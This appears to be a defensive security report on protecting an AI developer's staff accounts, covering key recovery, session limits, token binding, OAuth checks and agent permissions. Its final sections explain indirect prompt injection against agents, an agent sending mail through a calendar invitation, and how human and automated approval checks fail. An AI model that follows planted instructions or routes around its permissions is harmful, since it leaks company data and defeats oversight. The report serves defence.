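Someone will eventually lose both keys. NIST recognises four general ways to recover an account: a recovery code the user saved earlier, a code sent to an address on file, a code sent to a trusted contact, or a repeat of the original identity check. It also lets organisations use other methods, such as a conversation with a support agent, if they analyse the risk and document the choice.

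The strictest recovery rules apply only to people whose identity the organisation first checked in person. To regain access, they must match a biometric, such as a facial image, recorded at that meeting. If the original check was weaker, an account with the strongest type of login can be recovered under the same rules as an account one level down. A developer could therefore follow the standard, issue hardware keys to everyone, and still have a recovery process that is easier to fool than the login.

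An obvious way around security keys is to call the help desk. An impostor can say that both keys were in a stolen bag and ask the technician to register a new one before an urgent deadline. If the technician asks for an employee number and a manager's name, the impostor may know both, since suppliers hold such records and sometimes leak them. Similar questions gave weak protection in the Google study, where asking for the phone number on file stopped 26% of phishing attempts and asking where the user had last logged in stopped 10%. The technician should not rely on recognising the caller's voice either, because NIST forbids voice comparison as a way to verify identity at login.

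For privileged accounts, the best fix is probably to take the power to replace lost keys away from ordinary technicians. A developer can require the employee to appear in person, or have a manager who knows them confirm the request on a video call that the manager starts. It can also require a second person to approve the new key, and withhold the account's sensitive permissions for about a day while it notifies every address on file. An engineer will sometimes lose a day's work this way, but few people lose two keys at once, and NIST accepts that recovery may involve long waits.

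Contractors are harder to cover than staff, but Yubico, which makes the keys, reports in *Google defends against account takeovers and reduces IT costs* that Google's rollout included both. Anthropic's published requirements for partners who run its models call for multi-factor login but don't specify hardware keys, so a partner could apparently comply with text message codes.

A hardware key protects an account less if another company controls recovery. When a contractor signs in through their employer's identity provider, the employer's help desk decides who gets a new key, and the developer may never hear about it. A developer can avoid this by issuing its own accounts and keys to contractors with privileged access and handling recovery itself. It also needs the supplier to report a contractor's departure promptly so that it can cancel their key, which NIST requires once the holder is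 no longer eligible.

### Weaker logins left switched on

A key protects an account only if an attacker can't get in another way. If the identity provider also accepts text message codes, an attacker can use a fake page to tell the engineer that the key isn't responding and ask for a code instead. The attacker then relays the code as before and logs in without the key.

Google's *New research* (2019), a summary of the study by Doerfler and colleagues, reports that no users who "exclusively" used security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. Google's login system also asked for the strongest proof of identity that the account's owner should be able to give, and did not offer an easier test to anyone who failed. As a result, some genuine users are locked out until they return to a familiar device or network.

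Account recovery can create the same weakness. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) examined how 71 websites handle users who lose a second factor, and warns that letting them back in with only a password makes their accounts significantly easier to take over. As the title suggests, some support teams respond to the loss by turning off multi-factor authentication (MFA).

To close this gap, a developer has to disable the other sign-in methods for privileged accounts, not just encourage people to use keys. It also has to look for logins that bypass the identity provider. A code host that accepts single sign-on may still have an old local password for the same engineer, and an attacker who finds that password can log in without the key. Companies tend to keep such passwords in case the identity provider goes down. A few emergency accounts, each with its own hardware key and an alarm on every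 use, would serve the same purpose with much less exposure.

### Why keys would not have stopped the forum attack

Hacktron's researchers got from OpenAI's forum into staff accounts without faking a login, so hardware keys would not have stopped them. If every employee who signed in to the forum had used a key, the identity provider would have verified the keys and issued the same tokens.

A key could still have helped at the last step if the employee had needed to touch it before Codex could open the pull request. Codex or the code host would have had to require a new signature from the key, because the flaw had made a token from an earlier login unreliable.

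## How far do session limits contain a stolen login?

Session limits determine how long an attacker can use a session token copied after a genuine login. A company usually sets several limits on different systems, and a long limit on one can defeat shorter limits on the others.

| Limit | When access ends | How a thief can get around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idle timeout | After a set time without activity | Send a request now and then |
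| Absolute lifetime | A set time after login, however active the user is | Use the session to obtain some other access first |
| Access-token life | When the token expires, often within an hour | Use a refresh token to get a new one |
| Refresh-token life | When the token expires or its issuer cancels it, which may take months | Keep renewing until then |
| Fresh login before a sensitive action | At once, for that action | Trick the user into logging in again, or wait until they do |

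Idle timeouts work best against thieves who don't use a stolen login right away. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes how criminals bundle, trade and sell the logins that their malware collects. Someone who buys an engineer's session the next morning can't use it if it timed out an hour after the engineer stopped work. But a thief who starts immediately can keep the session open until it reaches its absolute lifetime limit, because any activity resets the idle timer.

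The identity provider and the services behind it run separate sessions, and NIST's *Session Management* says that ending one does not end the other. If the issue tracker ends its session after 12 hours but the identity provider's session lasts 30 days, a thief with a copy of the provider's cookie can get a new tracker session without logging in. The provider can report when the engineer last logged in, so the tracker can prevent this by refusing a new session if that login was too long ago.

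NIST warns that delegated access can outlast all of these sessions, so a strict session limit for engineers does not end the access of a scheduling app they approved last spring. One partial remedy is to make each refresh token work only once and issue a replacement every time. If a thief uses a copied token and the genuine app later presents the same one, the issuer will detect that two parties hold it. *NEBULA* (2026), a specification for such tokens, traces the idea to the cookies behind "remember me" boxes. The method depends on the genuine app presenting its token again, so it could miss a theft from an app that the employee tried once and forgot. It also fails if the attacker controls the app's servers and takes over the renewals.

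### NIST's limits

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, part of the current standard SP 800-63B-4 (published in July 2025), sets limits for three levels of login.

| Level | Typical login | Absolute lifetime | Idle timeout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A password | 30 days, recommended | None required |
| 2 | Two kinds of proof | 24 hours, recommended | 1 hour, recommended |
| 3 | A key that nobody can copy, plus a PIN or password | 12 hours, mandatory | 15 minutes, recommended |

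NIST requires an absolute session lifetime at every level, but the only figure it makes compulsory is 12 hours at level 3. After an idle timeout, a user at level 2 can get back in with just a password or a fingerprint, while a user at level 3 must repeat the full login.

NIST's earlier rules for level 2, preserved in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, required a new login every 12 hours and after 30 minutes without activity. NIST now recommends, rather than requires, a new login every 24 hours and after an hour without activity. It also allows longer sessions when a token works only on one device.

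These rules are for US agencies, so an AI developer can set its own limits. Anthropic lists session timeouts among the controls that protect its model weights but doesn't publish their length. Staff who log in with a hardware key and a PIN would roughly fit level 3, so 12 hours is a reasonable starting point for them.

### How much time a thief gets

If a thief copies a session token at a random moment in its lifetime L, the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to L. The average is L/2, or 15 days for a 30-day session and 6 hours for a 12-hour one. The chance that the token has at least time t left is 1 − t/L.

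The attack chains discussed earlier suggest two values for t. Anthropic described criminals who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about 3 hours. In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to work through a hardened simulated network.

| Token life | Average time left | Chance of at least 3 hours | Chance of at least 15.4 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
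| 30 days | 15 days | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 87.5% | 35.8% |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 75% | 0% |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 25% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0% | 0% |

Cutting sessions from 30 days to 12 hours reduces the average time a thief can use a stolen token by just over 98%, but three in four stolen tokens would still last long enough for the three-hour attack.

The table also overstates the protection short sessions give, because thefts don't happen at random moments. Ackerman and colleagues note that malware may wait for the user to log in to a new account and take the token then, which gives the thief nearly all of L instead of half.

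The other problem is that a thief needs the stolen token only long enough to create longer-lasting access, such as a new access key or a newly connected app. If that takes ten minutes, a one-hour token stolen at a random moment has an 83% chance of lasting long enough. Requiring a fresh login before anyone can create a key or connect an app would prevent this, and without that rule short sessions may do very little to contain the theft. The rule would also interrupt most engineers only rarely, since they seldom do either.

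### When the attacker stays inside the service

The calculation so far assumes a single theft. An attacker who controls a service that engineers log in to can collect each new token as it arrives. If every engineer opens the issue tracker daily, an attacker who controls the tracker will have collected a token for each of them within a day, whether the tokens last an hour or a month.

Short lives help more at services that people rarely visit. Suppose 200 employees each sign in to a supplier's forum once a year, at random times. (These numbers are invented.) An attacker who takes over the forum gets the tokens of everyone who signs in during the stay, plus any earlier tokens that haven't expired:

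| Attacker's stay | Employees exposed with 30-day tokens | Employees exposed with 12-hour tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 17 | Fewer than 1 |
| 30 days | 33 | 17 |

Shorter tokens cut the number of exposed employees by about 95% when an intruder leaves quickly and by about half when the intruder stays a month. Hacktron's researchers were in OpenAI's forum for less than a day, so if old sign-ins were exposed, the lifetime of those tokens may have considerably affected how many employees were exposed.

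Shorter tokens also help after the supplier removes the attacker. One-hour tokens all expire within an hour, while 30-day tokens have 15 days left on average. Until the tokens expire, the attacker can still open any service that accepts them.

### Tying a token to its holder

An ordinary token works for whoever has it. Three methods link the token to a private key, so a copy is useless without the key.

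**Mutual TLS.** In TLS, the encryption behind ordinary secure web connections, normally only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the connecting program also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues explain how to use this for tokens in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the program's certificate in the token. The service compares that fingerprint with the certificate on the current connection and refuses the request if they differ.

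Binding a token to a private key stops a thief who finds the token in a log or a database but doesn't have the key. Malware on the user's machine can copy a key stored in an ordinary file, and it may be able to send requests using a key stored in hardware.

Mutual TLS works better for connections between servers than for people's browsers. The service has to request a certificate before it receives the token, so companies often need separate addresses for protected traffic. Browsers also handle certificates clumsily. As of April 2026, Google was still developing a way to link browser sessions to these certificates.

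**Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)** does a similar job inside the web request, so it doesn't depend on how the connection was set up. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, an app creates its own key pair, and the issuer ties the app's tokens to the public key. With every request, the app sends a short signed proof covering the address it is contacting, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a digest of the token.

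A thief who copies only the token can't produce these proofs. A dishonest service that receives a token can't use it elsewhere either, because the proof includes the original address. Fett and colleagues consider this more robust than audience restriction, which they say many deployments have found too cumbersome.

Malicious code running inside the app can still use the app's key to sign proofs. It can even prepare proofs dated in the future and send them to the attacker along with the token. A server can block these future-dated proofs by requiring each proof to include a number the server has just generated, but the standard makes this optional.

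DPoP is at an early stage of adoption. As of July 2026, the login company Auth0 offered it only as an "Early Access" feature that customers had to request. Auth0's *Enable DPoP enterprise connections* says that a customer's own identity provider must also support the standard.

**Device-bound session credentials (DBSC)** protect the cookies in a browser, while DPoP protects tokens that apps hold (FIDO Alliance, *DBSC DPOP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication*, 2025). After a login, the browser creates a key pair, normally in the computer's security chip, and gives the site the public key. The site then issues a short-lived cookie. When the cookie expires, the browser holds back the next request, signs a challenge from the site and gets a new cookie, without the user seeing any of this.

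Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) targets malware that copies cookies and sends them to another machine. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* notes that such cookies keep working even after the malware is gone. With DBSC, the stolen copy soon expires and the thief can't renew it.

W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), describes two limits to this protection. Malware that stays on the computer can use the session there, because it can probably get the chip to sign. Malware that is present when the session starts can link the session to a key the attacker controls.

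Single sign-on creates a further gap. Malware that briefly controls a laptop could use the identity provider's existing session to open a new session at a relying service, tie the new session to the malware's own key, and take both off the laptop. W3C's fix makes the relying service use the same key as the identity provider's session, which the engineer presumably started before the malware arrived. Ackerman and colleagues listed this as work in progress in April 2026.

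Browsers have adopted DBSC quickly, but websites have been slow to do so. It became available in Chrome on Windows in April 2026, and Google announced in May that it was on by default for users of its office software (*Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). The French site Clubic reported a gradual extension to Macs in August (Belfiore, *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session*, 2026). Google says session theft has fallen significantly where DBSC is in use, but it gives no figures.

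*We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) reports that Report URI, a web security service, offered DBSC on every login from 1 September. Three weeks later, 67.7% of its active sessions were using it. Its users are mostly developers and security professionals, so this figure is a fairly good guide to how widely an AI developer's staff might be able to use DBSC, though less so for the general public. Helme also believes the site was among the first outside Google to deploy DBSC fully. If so, most of the third-party services an engineer uses probably don't offer it yet. Support in common web frameworks is also new. *Experimental support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in ASP.NET Core* (Lock, 2026) describes a preview in Microsoft's framework.

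The rollout was harder than the design suggests. *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* (Helme) reports that the site's first version logged some users out at random, because a page could send the old cookie while the browser was fetching a new one, and the server wrongly treated this as theft. Two other bugs silently turned protected sessions back into ordinary ones. Logins through an outside identity provider often failed to link to the device, and Chrome didn't retry.

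Sites normally accept ordinary cookies from browsers that don't support Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), so that no one is locked out. An AI developer chooses its employees' laptops and browsers, so for privileged accounts it could reasonably refuse any session without a device key. It would then notice immediately if a session failed to link to its device, because the engineer would be unable to work.

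None of the three methods helps much if the breached company is the one holding the token. OpenAI's identity provider issued sign-in tokens to the forum. Even if it had tied them to a key on the forum's server, researchers who controlled that server could probably have used the key as well. Binding would have been more useful in the Vercel case, where an attacker reportedly copied app tokens out of Context.ai's servers. If each token had depended on a key locked in hardware there, the attacker could have used the tokens only while they still had access to those servers.

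### Why access can outlast a cancelled account

When a developer disables an employee's account, a service that checks every token with the issuer will shut that person out at once, but a service that accepts self-contained signed tokens won't, because it never contacts the issuer and so can't detect that the account has been disabled.

The usual trade-off is to pair short-lived, self-contained access tokens with refresh tokens that the issuer checks. Once the issuer cancels the refresh token, the thief can't get new access tokens and loses access when the current one expires. With one-hour access tokens, that happens 30 minutes after cancellation on average, and an hour after at most.

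Microsoft's identity service, Entra, lets administrators deactivate a suspicious app without deleting its records. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026), a deactivated app can't get new access tokens or sign users in. Administrators shouldn't assume that deactivation also cancels the tokens the app already has.

Identity providers and services can shorten the delay by sending each other messages about active sessions, using a standard called the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). For example, if an administrator ends an engineer's session or the engineer's laptop fails a security check, the identity provider sends each connected service a signed message, and the service can end its own session within seconds. A code host that detects strange behaviour can also warn the identity provider. Both sides have to support the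 standard, and the service has to act on the messages it receives, so an attacker who controls the service can ignore them.

The gain depends on how long the sessions would otherwise have lasted. Anthropic discovered the Cathedral intrusion after two days. Suppose a company takes two days to notice a theft and then cancels the account. If the stolen token keeps being renewed until then and has half its life left at that point, instant signals would remove the following share of the thief's total time:

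- 1% with one-hour tokens
- 11% with 12-hour sessions
- 88% with 30-day sessions

CAEP is therefore most useful for suppliers that insist on long sessions. For services that already use one-hour tokens, the developer would gain more from faster detection.

### What short limits cost

Under a 12-hour limit, most engineers log in once a day, which is a small burden. A 15-minute idle timeout is more annoying because it interrupts anyone who reads a long document or goes to a short meeting. If ten services each required a separate login every hour, an engineer would face 80 prompts in an eight-hour day. Single sign-on avoids most of these prompts, but only by relying on the identity provider's longer session.

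Requiring people to log in too often can also make accounts less secure. NIST warns that constant login prompts encourage workarounds, such as software that remembers a PIN. People who see a prompt twenty times a day may also stop reading it, which would make an attacker's extra request easier to miss. Hardware keys reduce this danger, but malware on the engineer's own computer might still make a request that the engineer approves with a careless touch. It seems better to save prompts for important actions, so that people notice an unexpected one.

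Long-running jobs are a particular problem for AI developers because a training run can last for weeks. If the run depends on an engineer's 12-hour session, it will stop when the session expires. The engineer may then be tempted to paste a permanent key into the job, which is far worse than a long session. A better design gives the job its own identity, with access only to what that run needs, and renews its tokens automatically.

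Automatic renewal has to be very reliable. A 30-day run with 12-hour tokens needs about 60 renewals. If each renewal works 99.9% of the time, about 6% of runs will have at least one failure. With one-hour tokens, a run needs 720 renewals, and about 51% of runs will have at least one failure. The job therefore needs to renew early enough to try again after a failure. Because these tokens belong to machines, mutual TLS is a natural way to protect them.

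### Different limits for email, code and weights

A single session limit for every system would be too strict for email or too loose for model weights. The figures below are inferred from NIST's limits and the calculations above, not from a study.

| Access | Absolute lifetime | Idle timeout | Actions that need a fresh touch of the security key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email, chat and calendar | 24 hours | 1 hour | Connecting an app, forwarding mail to an outside address |
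| Internal code | 12 hours | 1 hour | Creating an access key, connecting an app, approving changes to training or security code |
| Identity administration | 1 hour | 15 minutes | Any change to another person's login or permissions |
| Model weights | The length of the task, up to a few hours | 15 minutes | Starting each period of access |

Email gets the loosest limits because people use it all day. This is safe only if privileged accounts can't be recovered through an emailed link. Otherwise, someone who steals an email session could use it to get into everything else.

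For code, the limits do more to prevent tampering than copying. An intruder could probably download a large repository within minutes, so reducing the session from 12 hours to 4 would make little difference. Alarms on unusual downloads and narrower permissions would help more. Requiring a fresh touch makes it harder for an intruder to change important code or create a key that outlasts the session.

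Identity administrators need short sessions because they can undo the protections on everyone else's accounts. They also tend to make changes in short bursts, so logging in again each time is only a modest burden.

Staff should need separate approval for each period of access to model weights, even if they have already logged in that day, and the access should end automatically, as a later section explains. The developer should also require a device key for these sessions, even if it can't yet do so for email. The developer controls the systems that hold the weights, so it doesn't have to wait for a supplier to add support.

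## How can sign-in and app permissions limit what a breached supplier reaches?

Short sessions limit how long a stolen token works. Sign-in rules and app permissions limit where it works and what it can do. They still help while the attacker has access to the supplier's systems. The developer controls many of these settings, but some work only if the supplier's software supports them.

### What a service should check in a token

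Suppose an engineer logs in to the developer's public forum, which a supplier runs. The identity provider might issue a token with these contents (the values are invented):

| Field | Example | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | login.developer.example | The identity provider that vouches for the engineer |
| Subject | 48213 | The engineer's permanent number at that provider |
| Audience | forum | The service that should accept the token |
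| Scope | Read name and email address | What the holder may do with it |
| Expiry | 10:30 today | When it stops working |

Real systems usually split these fields between an identity token, which tells the forum who has arrived, and an access token, which lets the forum fetch data. The provider signs each token, so anyone who alters a field invalidates the signature. A service that receives a token should check five things:

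1. The signature is valid and comes from an issuer the service trusts.
2. The audience is the service itself.
3. The token has not expired.
4. The scope covers what the holder is asking for.
5. The issuer and subject together match an account the service knows.

An attacker who controls the forum can collect tokens there and present them to the code host. If the code host skips the second check, it may let the attacker in, because the token is genuine and current and belongs to a real engineer. Audience restriction works only if every service makes that check.

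*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tells services to check on every request that the token names them. It recommends that each token name one service, or a small set if that isn't feasible, because a thief could try a stolen token at every service it names. A draft update, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), requires that the signed messages apps use to prove their own identity name only one recipient, because a receiver may accept a message if its name appears anywhere in the list.

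Audience restriction can't protect data stored in the forum. It also doesn't help if a token is meant for a powerful service and its scope is too broad. For example, the forum might need an access token for the developer's main account system so it can look up a member's name. If the scope also lets the holder act as that member, an attacker who steals the token can do so without breaking the audience rule. Overly broad scope may have been part of the problem at OpenAI's forum.

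### A valid token issued for the wrong application

Open WebUI is free software that organisations run on their own servers to chat with AI models. An August 2026 advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3652* (2026), described a flaw that let someone with a token issued for an unrelated application log in to Open WebUI as the token's owner. The flaw was in an optional feature that exchanged a token from an outside identity provider for an Open WebUI session. The software checked with the provider whether the token was valid and whose it was, but not which application it had been issued for.

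An attacker could therefore run another application on the same provider, wait for an employee to sign in to it, and use the resulting token to enter Open WebUI as that employee. Anyone can register an application with a public provider. The employee would not have to use Open WebUI during the attack, and an administrator's token would give the attacker an administrator's session.

The person who reported the flaw demonstrated it against a simulated provider. Open WebUI rejected a made-up token and a user from a domain that wasn't allowed. It accepted the victim's token from the attacker's application because the victim belonged to an allowed domain. Restricting login to company addresses therefore gives no protection against a stolen company identity.

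Several conditions limited the danger. The shortcut was off by default, and the ordinary login checked the token's audience properly. Microsoft's Entra also gives each person a different subject number at each application, so the attacker's token would not match the victim's account. But this protection is lost if an administrator sets Open WebUI to match accounts by email address.

Updating alone doesn't fix the flaw. The new version can check with the provider which application a token was issued for, but only if the administrator supplies a list of trusted applications. Google, Entra and GitHub don't support this check, so organisations that use them should leave the shortcut off. The check ignores an access token's audience field because that field names the service that should accept the token, not the application it was issued for, and because several providers let any application put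 another's name there. Developers should find out who can set the field before relying on it.

### What OAuth's current guidance asks for

RFC 9700 (Lodderstedt et al.), the main security guidance for OAuth, sets firm requirements and also makes recommendations that a company may set aside for good reason.

| Rule | Status | Chain it breaks | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return the user only to an exact, registered address | Required | The provider delivers a login to a page the attacker controls | The attacker controls the registered page |
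| Give tokens the narrowest useful scope | Recommended | A breached app uses permissions it never needed | The permissions it does need |
| Restrict each token's audience | Recommended | A breached service uses its tokens at another service | Data in the breached service |
| Bind tokens to a key held by the sender, for example with DPoP | Recommended | A thief copies tokens from a log or database | A thief who can also use the key |
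| Replace refresh tokens at each use, or bind them | Required for apps that can't keep a secret | A thief quietly renews a copied login for months | A thief who is the only one still renewing |
| End refresh tokens that nobody uses | Recommended | An attacker breaches an app that staff abandoned | Apps that keep working in the background |

The rule on exact addresses matters when suppliers run parts of a developer's website. After a login, the identity provider sends the browser back to the service with a code, which the service exchanges for a token. If the provider accepts any return address within the developer's domain, a hijacked forum on that domain might receive codes meant for the issue tracker. Requiring an exact match prevents this and takes little work beyond updating the list of accepted addresses when one changes.

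Replacing refresh tokens at each use is mainly meant for apps on phones and laptops. An app that runs on a supplier's servers must already use a secret to renew a login, so a thief needs that secret as well as the token. An intruder in those servers may well find both there.

A supplier can claim to support OAuth and still skip most of the measures in the table. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that some existing systems are incompatible with the new rules and that following the rules may stop products from working together. They expect the next version of the standard, OAuth 2.1, to include the guidance. OAuth 2.1 was still a draft in March 2026, according to Potaroo's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*.

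### Separate identities for staff and customers

A developer can give its employees two identities so that a forum login never gives access to work systems. The work identity is managed by a staff identity provider and gives access to mail, code and internal tools. The customer identity is an ordinary account with the provider that serves the public, and employees use it to post on the forum or register for events. The two providers sign tokens with different keys, and internal services accept only tokens from the staff provider.

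Attackers who took over the forum and found a flaw in the public login could still hijack employees' customer accounts, read their contents, and post false announcements under employees' names. That would be harmful, but much less serious than reaching internal code. Even if the flaw let any forum token open any customer account, the attackers could not get into the repository, because no customer account has access to it.

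The earlier example of fifty services gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If forty of them can do without staff identities, the yearly risk falls from 18.5% to 8.0%. The remaining ten probably hold more sensitive data than a forum does, but a developer can examine ten suppliers much more closely than fifty.

The main drawback of separating staff accounts from customer accounts is inconvenience. Employees have another account to manage, and some will log in with the wrong one. The developer also has to run two identity systems, or two well-separated parts of one, and check for places where they have merged. A system that links accounts with the same email address could undo the separation, so it is safer not to use work addresses for customer accounts.

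A stronger objection is that AI developers want their staff to use their own products. Employees who use a special internal product may miss problems that customers run into every day. OpenAI held an event in July 2026 on how its teams use Codex, with a speaker whose research covers people in both technical and non-technical roles (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's staff use the same version of Claude Code's permission system as customers by default, and Anthropic tested that system internally before releasing it to customers.

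Employees can use the same version of ChatGPT or Claude as the public through a staff workspace that accepts only the staff identity provider. The company would lose some everyday testing of the public login, but employees could test it with customer accounts that have no work access. The loss seems small for forums, help sites and event pages, where staff rarely need their work identity.

OpenAI already had a partial version of this 11 weeks before Hacktron's attack. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes requiring employees to log in to Codex through ChatGPT and tying those logins to the company's workspace. This stops an engineer from using Codex for work through a personal account, and it gives the security team records of what Codex does. It doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over a workspace account. Settings on company laptops also can't restrict an attacker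 who uses the account from another computer, although settings attached to the workspace might.

### When a dead company's domain comes up for sale

Many services identify people by their email addresses, which someone else can later acquire. In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, Ayrey describes buying a failed startup's domain and recreating its former employees' email accounts. The old messages were gone, but Ayrey could use "Sign in with Google" to enter the employees' old accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and services that held their tax documents and social security numbers.

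Google tells a service a user's domain and email address. A service that checks only these can't distinguish a domain's new owner from a former employee. Ayrey found more than 100,000 domains of failed startups for sale. Assuming ten employees per startup and ten services per employee, he estimated that more than 10 million accounts were exposed. That estimate is very rough because it assumes that all those startups used Google and that their accounts still exist. Ayrey's firm, Truffle Security, also sells security tools. But he did demonstrate the weakness by logging in to real accounts.

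The subject number ought to prevent this, because a recreated account should get a new one. Ayrey considers it unreliable and quotes an unnamed engineer at a large company, who found that the number changed in about 0.04% of Google logins. For a consumer service, that means locking out hundreds of genuine users a week. The objection is much weaker for privileged staff, because an AI developer whose staff logged in 5,000 times a day would see about two mismatches a day and could ask those two people to prove their identity again.

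Google initially declined to fix the problem. In December 2024, after a security conference accepted Ayrey's talk, Google reopened the report, paid him $1,337 and said it was working on a fix.

An active AI developer is unlikely to let its main domain lapse, but it may forget the old domains of startups it buys, or leave guest accounts open in its chat system after the contractor whose employees used them goes out of business. It should renew the domains it acquires and delete guest accounts when a contract ends. Its services should also match sign-ins to accounts by issuer and subject. The issuer matters because, as Obsidian Security explains, people can register almost any email address with any common identity provider, so the same address may appear at several of them.

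### Deciding which apps staff may connect

The Vercel breach began with an app that an employee had connected to a work account. Companies often let each employee decide which apps to connect. Trend Micro argues that every connected app is in effect a supplier with lasting access to company data, so companies should review each app before it is connected, reapprove it periodically and watch for unusual use.

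Companies usually start with an allowlist of apps that employees can connect, and employees have to ask an administrator about anything else. The administrator should approve specific permissions as well as the app itself. For example, a scheduling app may need to see when people are free, but not the contents of their meetings. Approving an app only for the team that asked for it is also safer, because if it is approved for the whole company, a breach of the supplier could expose everyone's calendar.

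Approved apps get breached too, as Drift was, and only narrow permissions limit the damage when that happens. Allowlists also slow people down, and if approval takes three weeks, some employees will paste company data into the app by hand, where the security team can't see it. To get people to use the list, a developer needs to answer most requests within a day or two.

Old permissions can accumulate quickly. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 engineers each connect three apps a year and use each one for two months. About 500 connections are in use at any time. If none expires, 9,000 will be live after three years. If each expires after three months without use, about 1,250 will be live, or 86% fewer. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman warns that AI is making forgotten permissions easier for attackers to find and exploit, which makes expiry more valuable.

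If an app's access expires only after a period without use, an app that copies a calendar every night keeps its access even if the employee forgot it a year ago, and a thief can keep a stolen token valid by using it. It's better to base expiry on when the employee last opened the app, where the service records that, and to require a fresh approval once a year regardless.

The developer also needs an inventory that records who connected each app, when, with what permissions, and who approved it. When a supplier announces a breach, the security team can use the inventory to find every affected account and cancel the app's access. Without it, they may have to ask thousands of employees which apps they connected. Trend Micro notes that Google keeps its records of app access for only six months on many subscriptions, so a company that wants a longer history has to copy them elsewhere. Google's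 records also don't cover apps that staff have connected to the code host or the chat system, so each of those needs its own list.

### Why a connected AI agent turns one account into many

An engineer may let an AI assistant read code, search the company's chat and draft emails. An attacker who takes over the assistant's account can do the same without logging in to any of those services. Tom's Hardware reports that the employee account in the OpenAI attack was linked to GitHub, Slack and email. An attacker can ask the assistant in plain English to search all three, without learning how each service works.

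An attacker can sometimes do harm without taking over the account. Agents read web pages, documents and the output of outside tools, and an attacker can plant instructions for the agent in any of these, which is called indirect prompt injection. In comments sent to NIST in March, Anthropic (2026) explains that agents have no reliable way to recognise such instructions. It adds that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change how the tool behaves after a company has approved it.

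Weaknesses in the agent service can also expose its connections. According to hasamba's *AI Security*, a short online summary, the security company BeyondTrust found a flaw in Codex that let an attacker steal users' GitHub tokens. BeyondTrust reported it on 16 December 2025, and OpenAI issued a first fix a week later.

Würtele and colleagues describe a more general problem in services that hold connections to many tools. If a user connects a malicious tool, that tool can cause the service to mix up which connection the user is setting up, giving the attacker the user's access to a legitimate tool. If one company stores connections for many others, the attack can cross from one customer to another. To prevent this, the service should give each connection its own identifier and return address, and stop the setup if the reply doesn't match the connection the user started.

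### Separate agent identities, narrow tasks and confirmed writes

An agent that acts under an engineer's name can usually do whatever the engineer has allowed that connection to do, and the code host's records may not show which of them acted. Giving the agent its own identity fixes both problems. The developer can grant it less access than the engineer has, and can shut it off without locking the engineer out. An attacker who takes over the engineer's account may still be able to give the agent orders, but the agent can carry them out only with its own permissions.

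Anthropic lists open questions about what should happen when one agent passes work to another, including which permissions the second agent inherits and whether it may pass the first agent's credentials to a third. Until there is a standard answer, a cautious rule would be to give each agent no more access than the one before it and to bar all of them from passing credentials on.

Permissions can also cover only a single task. An agent fixing a bug might get write access to one repository for an hour and no access to mail. Some products already offer parts of this. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* describes how administrators can turn on or off connected apps, and individual actions within them, for particular roles. According to OpenAI's documentation, administrators can also allowlist tool servers, which link an agent to outside tools, and Codex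 checks a server's identity as well as its name.

OpenAI's rules for its own staff let Codex view pull requests on GitHub without asking for approval. If the hijacked account had been limited to viewing, Hacktron couldn't have opened its pull request, but a thief could still have read everything the connection covered. To protect secret code, the developer therefore has to limit which repositories an agent can read, as well as what it can change.

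An agent may also be able to do things that its list of permissions doesn't show. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email access that sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. An attacker might use the same route to get data out of a company, so permission to edit anything outsiders can see deserves as much care as permission to send email.

The obvious safeguard for the remaining risky actions is to ask a person to confirm them, but people are bad at this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session:

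| Who checked the command | Dangerous commands caught |
| --- | --- |
| The testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's automated check | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either of them | 943 (89.6%) |

Adding people to the automated check stopped only six more commands. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than engineers at work. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the automated check. But an effect this large is unlikely to disappear entirely in real use. The decline in the testers' catch rate is further reason to save prompts for important actions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they seem to read plans more carefully.

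User confirmations and automated checks on an agent's actions were not designed for stolen accounts. An attacker can approve any confirmation that appears in the hijacked session. An automated check that compares an action with the user's wishes has a similar weakness, because the attacker's instructions appear to come from the user. For example, OpenAI's automatic reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. Important changes by an agent on a privileged account should therefore also require a fresh touch of the hardware key.

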